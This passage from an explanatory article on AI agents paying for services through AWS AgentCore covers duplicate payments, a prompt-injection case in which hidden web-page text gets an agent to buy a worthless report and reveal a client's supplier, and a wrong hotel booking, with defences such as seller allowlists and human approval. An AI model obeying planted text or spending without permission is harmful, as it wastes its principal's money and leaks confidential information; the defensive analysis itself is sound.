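An agent can also pay twice for the same thing. If the connection drops after step 7, the seller has been paid but the agent hasn't received the safety record, so it may start again from step 1 and pay a second time. AWS acknowledges that retries can cause repeated payments and that an agent may misread a response as permission to spend. The session limit stops the agent after a few mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish a repeated payment from a new purchase. The developer can reduce the risk by saving each signed proof and having the agent ask the seller about the first payment before making another.

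Manipulation is harder to prevent. Suppose an attacker hides text in a web page telling the agent to buy a "verified supplier report" for 90 cents. The session is new and has a $1 limit, so the payment passes AgentCore's checks on time and amount, and the wallet signs it. The agent has stayed within its budget but bought something worthless from the attacker. It may also have revealed which supplier the retailer is investigating, since it had to name the supplier in its request.

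A lower limit would reduce the loss but might also block useful reports. The retailer could instead give the agent a short list of approved sellers and have the software that requests payments reject any other seller. This would give up some of the benefit of letting an agent find new services while it works. For a seller outside the list, an employee could approve the first purchase after checking what the agent would buy and what information it would send.

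Approval matters more when purchases are larger. The travel company Travala uses AgentCore payments to let people book hotels through an AI assistant. A traveller might set a limit of $400 and receive a genuine $350 booking for the wrong weekend. Checking the seller and the spending limit wouldn't catch this mistake, because the seller is honest and the price is within the limit. Before the wallet signs the payment, the booking software should show the traveller the hotel, dates, price and cancellation terms from the seller's offer for approval.
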